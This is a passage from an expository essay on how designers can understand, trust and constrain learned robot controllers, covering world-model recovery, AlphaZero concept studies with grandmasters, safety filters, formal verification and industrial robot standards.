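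Bringsjord has since conceded, in an interview with Robert Marks (Mind Matters, *Thinking Machines?*, 2020), that learned systems are black boxes and so meet the condition about their developers. He still denied that the Go program AlphaGo or a lane-keeping car passes the test, because people already know the function that the network is learning to approximate. This adds a fourth requirement to the test, that people have no algorithm for the task.

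People know a good rule for keeping a car in its lane. For a robot on gravel, they can say what counts as success, but they can't write down the right twelve joint positions for every set of 323 inputs. Bringsjord could reply that a long enough search would find them, as it would find perfect play in Go. The designers would then know the answer only in the sense that chess players know whether White can force a win, which the rules determine but no one has worked out.

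The Lovelace Test is of little use for deciding whether a robot has exceeded the explanation limit, because the result depends almost entirely on how much an explanation has to include. Asking designers to predict what a controller will do in a new situation gives a clearer answer, and they can get better at predicting by studying the controller.

### Recovering what an agent has learned about the world

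Designers might start by finding out what a controller has learned about its surroundings. In 1991, Brooks argued that a robot could behave intelligently without learning an explicit description of the world, because the world is its own best model. But Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model, at least implicitly. The term has many meanings (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026), but here it means a table of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the world to another.

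People can recover this table by making the agent choose between goals. Suppose a robot's foot holds on a loose stone 70% of the time, and its designers don't know this figure. They offer the robot two goals:

- Press the green button, then step on the stone 20 times, with the foot holding at most 13 times.
- Press the red button, then step on the stone 20 times, with the foot holding more than 13 times.

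The foot has a 61% chance of holding more than 13 times, so a good robot presses the red button. If the designers raise the number to 14, the chance of exceeding it is only 42%, and the robot presses the green button. The switch at 14 gives an estimate of 14/20, or 0.7. The designers have learned how slippery the stone is from the robot's choices, without looking inside its network.

The theorem limits the error in such estimates:

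|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate. The agent must handle goals with up to n steps in sequence, and its chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. For an event with a probability of one half, a perfect agent (δ = 0) that can handle 51 steps gives an estimate within 0.1 of the true probability. An agent half as successful as the best possible (δ = 0.5) must handle 101 steps for the same guarantee. For an estimate within 0.01, even a perfect agent must handle goals of up to 5,001 steps.

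The guarantee is weak for rare events, which are the ones safety engineers care most about. If an accident has a probability of 0.001, the error with 51 steps could be as large as 0.006, six times that probability. Richens and colleagues explain that an imperfect agent may never have needed to learn about such events.

Ashby had similarly argued in 1970, with Roger Conant, that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that this earlier theorem shows only that the controller does not act at random. The controller might still take the same action in every state. A robot that always pushes an object against a wall controls the object's position perfectly, but nobody could learn anything about how the object moves from the robot's behavior.

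The new theorem also has demanding assumptions. The world must have a finite number of states and fixed probabilities, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a robot that can break permanently, because it couldn't return to a working state. The agent must also observe the state completely and never choose its actions at random.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed the last two assumptions, provided that δ is below one half. The result covers even a robot whose sensors give the same reading everywhere. Because the goals have no deadline, this robot can press the right button and then move at random until it has stepped on the stone 20 times. It has to know the odds to choose the button, but it may achieve the goal without ever finding out that it has.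 Cifuentes points out that the theorem might fail if speed counted, and that a robot need not know the underlying world if people set its goals in terms of what it observes.

Agents with only immediate goals are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover any of the probabilities from an agent whose goals all concern the next state, even if it achieves them as often as possible. The theorem also doesn't cover a specialized robot such as ANYmal D, which accepts only velocities as goals.

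Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the average error was still low and fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. That world had 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities to estimate. If each of ANYmal D's inputs had only ten possible values, there would be 10³²³ combinations, so nobody could apply the method directly to its controller. Richens and colleagues leave larger-scale methods to future work.

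If researchers develop such methods, designers could learn facts from a robot that they didn't know when they built it. The robot would still have exceeded the knowledge limit before its designers learned those facts. But designers can ask only about states that they can describe. They could not have asked about the effect that Thompson's circuit used to measure time, because nobody knew how to describe it.

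The recovered table also describes the world, not the network. Richens and colleagues stress that an agent may contain this information without using it to plan. A designer with a perfect table could work out what a good robot should do on the loose stone, but not how this robot's network chooses what to do.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

To explain how a network works, researchers have to examine its internal activity. With the older ANYmal, for example, they could record the network's activity while a foot was trapped and while it was free. They could then train a simple program, called a probe, to tell from the recordings whether the foot was trapped. If changing that activity made the robot lift a free foot, they would have found part of the mechanism behind its reflex.

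A probe like this can find only what researchers think to look for. Chess is useful for studying this problem because players have spent centuries naming its ideas. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, examined a network that had learned chess without seeing a human game. They found many close matches between its internal activity and human concepts that nobody had given it. People may therefore be able to understand a learned controller partly because it has rediscovered ideas they already had, as ANYmal rediscovered the foot-lifting reflex.

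Human concepts may match a network less well in the layers that contribute most to its performance. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength, accuracy fell to 50–65%. The deeper layers might contain ideas that people lack, or familiar ideas in a form that is harder to read.

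Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find ideas of the first kind and teach them to people. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations of the game. The researchers compared its internal activity along the continuation it preferred with its activity along a worse one, and looked for a list of weights v that satisfied

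v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activity after t moves of the preferred continuation and the worse one, respectively. The product v · z adds up the activity of the network's units, each multiplied by its weight in v. The researchers chose v to have few large weights so that it would pick out one idea rather than a mixture. They did not have to name the idea beforehand.

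To remove useless candidates, the researchers first tested whether an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn each concept from examples and apply it to new positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only those that patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce better than patterns from human games could, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new ones. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

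| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. It rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black to push a pawn, and only then retreated it to that square. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough for White to give up its queen, which many experts would have protected. Without the pawn move, White would have been losing.

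Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. The later puzzles may have been easier, and seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged the players to look for strange moves in general. All four players saw the solutions, so there was no comparison with players who had only practised. A puzzle counted as solved only if the player's answer matched AlphaZero's.

That last feature makes the study a fairly direct test of the explanation limit, because the players had to find AlphaZero's choices in positions they had not seen. They improved but still missed more than half of them. They learned from examples rather than a stated rule. The researchers found the concepts hard to put into words and warn that their descriptions may miss something. People can evidently learn to use part of what a network has learned before anyone can say exactly what it is.

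Robots may be harder to learn from than chess programs. A chess player can study one position for as long as necessary, whereas a walking robot's decisions may depend on small changes in many joints over a fraction of a second. Full access to a machine doesn't guarantee that people will understand it, as Thompson and Layzell found with their 32-cell circuit.

### Why engineers distrust designs they cannot explain

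A company may need to sell a robot before anyone can explain how its controller works, and buyers may not trust it. In *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, Ronald and Sipper doubt that anyone would trust their life to a bridge that Funes and Pollack evolved, because it has no recognizable pillars, arches or cables, even though it is structurally stable. They say that people usually judge such things by familiarity, as they do food and aeroplanes, and call this "trust-by-familiarity".

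They think this unease also has a sound engineering reason. Engineers design a machine in one set of terms, such as weights and connections, and customers judge it in another, such as whether it recognizes a face. In conventional engineering, a theory connects the two, and engineers know the conditions in which they can rely on that theory. Engineers have no such theory for a trained network or an evolved robot.

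Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, imagine two robots in the same office building. One is a mail cart that follows painted lines, and its engineer can predict where it will go using simple geometry. The other has evolved to pick up rubbish, and in tests it collects 72% of what it finds. Its engineer can measure this figure but can only guess how the robot's sensors and control program produce it. Ronald and Sipper call the second case "unsurprising surprise", because the engineer expects the robot to work but doesn't know how it does.

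Their earlier paper describes an imaginary face scanner that identifies 98.5% of faces in the laboratory but only 2.3% on its first day at a city hall. The engineer traces the failure to the lighting and fixes it by retraining the scanner on the spot. But the engineer still can't explain the failure in terms of the network, and so has little idea what other change might cause another one.

Ronald and Sipper recommend extremely rigorous testing. They also expect some of the surprise to fade after years of experience with a method. Engineers can test a controller without being able to explain it, but testing is slow when failures are rare. Suppose a company wants 95% confidence that its robots cause fewer than one serious accident per 100,000 hours. If accidents happen at a constant rate, the robots must run for about 300,000 hours without a serious accident. Boston Dynamics' test fleet, at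 2,000 hours a week, would take nearly three years. The result would apply only to the conditions in the test, and the company might have to start again after updating the network.

### A filter between the controller and the motors

Engineers can also place a small program, called a safety filter, between a learned controller and the motors. The filter passes on the controller's safe commands and replaces unsafe ones. It can do this even if nobody understands how the controller chooses its commands.

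Take a wheeled robot driving straight towards a wall. It is d metres away and moving at v metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by b metres per second squared. Every T seconds, the controller asks for an acceleration a. The filter allows the command only if

d − vT − ½aT² ≥ (v + aT)² / (2b)

The left side is the robot's distance from the wall after T seconds, and the right side is the distance it will then need to stop. If the command fails the test, the filter applies maximum braking.

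Suppose the robot is 1.3 metres from the wall and moving at 2 metres per second, with b = 2 and T = 0.1. If the controller outputs an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the robot would be 1.095 metres from the wall after time T and need 1.1025 metres to stop, so the filter brakes. At constant speed, the robot would have 1.1 metres left and need only 1, so the filter would allow it. A less abrupt filter could reduce the acceleration to about 0.93 metres per second squared, the highest value that passes.

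If the robot starts with enough room to stop, it will never hit the wall. Every command that the filter allows leaves enough room to stop, and braking uses only the room that the robot already had. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so it holds whether the controller is excellent, faulty or random. But it doesn't guarantee that the robot will do anything useful.

The guarantee depends on a model that people wrote. If the floor is wet and the brakes achieve only half the assumed deceleration, the robot needs 2 metres to stop from 2 metres per second. The filter may let the robot come as close as 1 metre to the wall at that speed, and the robot would then hit the wall at about 1.4 metres per second. The filter also needs correct measurements of distance and speed, so it could not prevent a collision with a glass wall that the sensor can't detect.

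Engineers can assume the worst floor they expect, but the robot then has to slow down earlier on every floor. They make the same trade-off when they hold back some of a racing drone's thrust. A filter can also stop a robot from benefiting from what it has learned. If the robot learned to stop in half the distance by turning its wheels sideways, the filter would still brake at the old distance until somebody measured the new one. The designers' knowledge would again limit the robot's performance, even though they didn't write its controller.

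A wheeled robot can make itself safe by stopping, but a running ANYmal would probably fall if a filter froze its legs in mid-stride. The filter would need a backup controller that could bring the robot to a stable stance, and the engineers would have to show that this backup worked from every state in which the filter might use it.

### Proofs and safety standards

In formal verification, a program proves mathematically what a network could do for every input in a given range, rather than testing one input at a time. Suppose one unit computes max(0, 2x − 3y + 1), and both x and y lie between 0 and 1. Then 2x − 3y + 1 lies between −2 and 3, so the output lies between 0 and 3. If this output sets a motor's torque and the safe limit is 4, no input in the range can push the torque above the limit. The proof requires knowing the weights, but not what the unit is for.

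In a network with many layers, this simple method soon gives ranges that are too wide to be useful, because it ignores how the units' outputs depend on one another. More exact methods take much more computation. A proof about torque doesn't show that the robot will stay upright. To prove that, engineers have to combine the network with equations for the robot and the ground, so they again face the problem of modeling mud.

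Safety standards for industrial robots focus on hazards and protective measures. The main international standard, ISO 10218, revised in 2025, requires an assessment of the risks in the robot's intended use. Where people share its workspace, the robot can keep far enough away to stop before it touches anyone, or it can limit the force of any contact. A manufacturer can show that a robot stops in time without explaining how its network chooses a movement, but someone has to know how far the robot travels before it stops.
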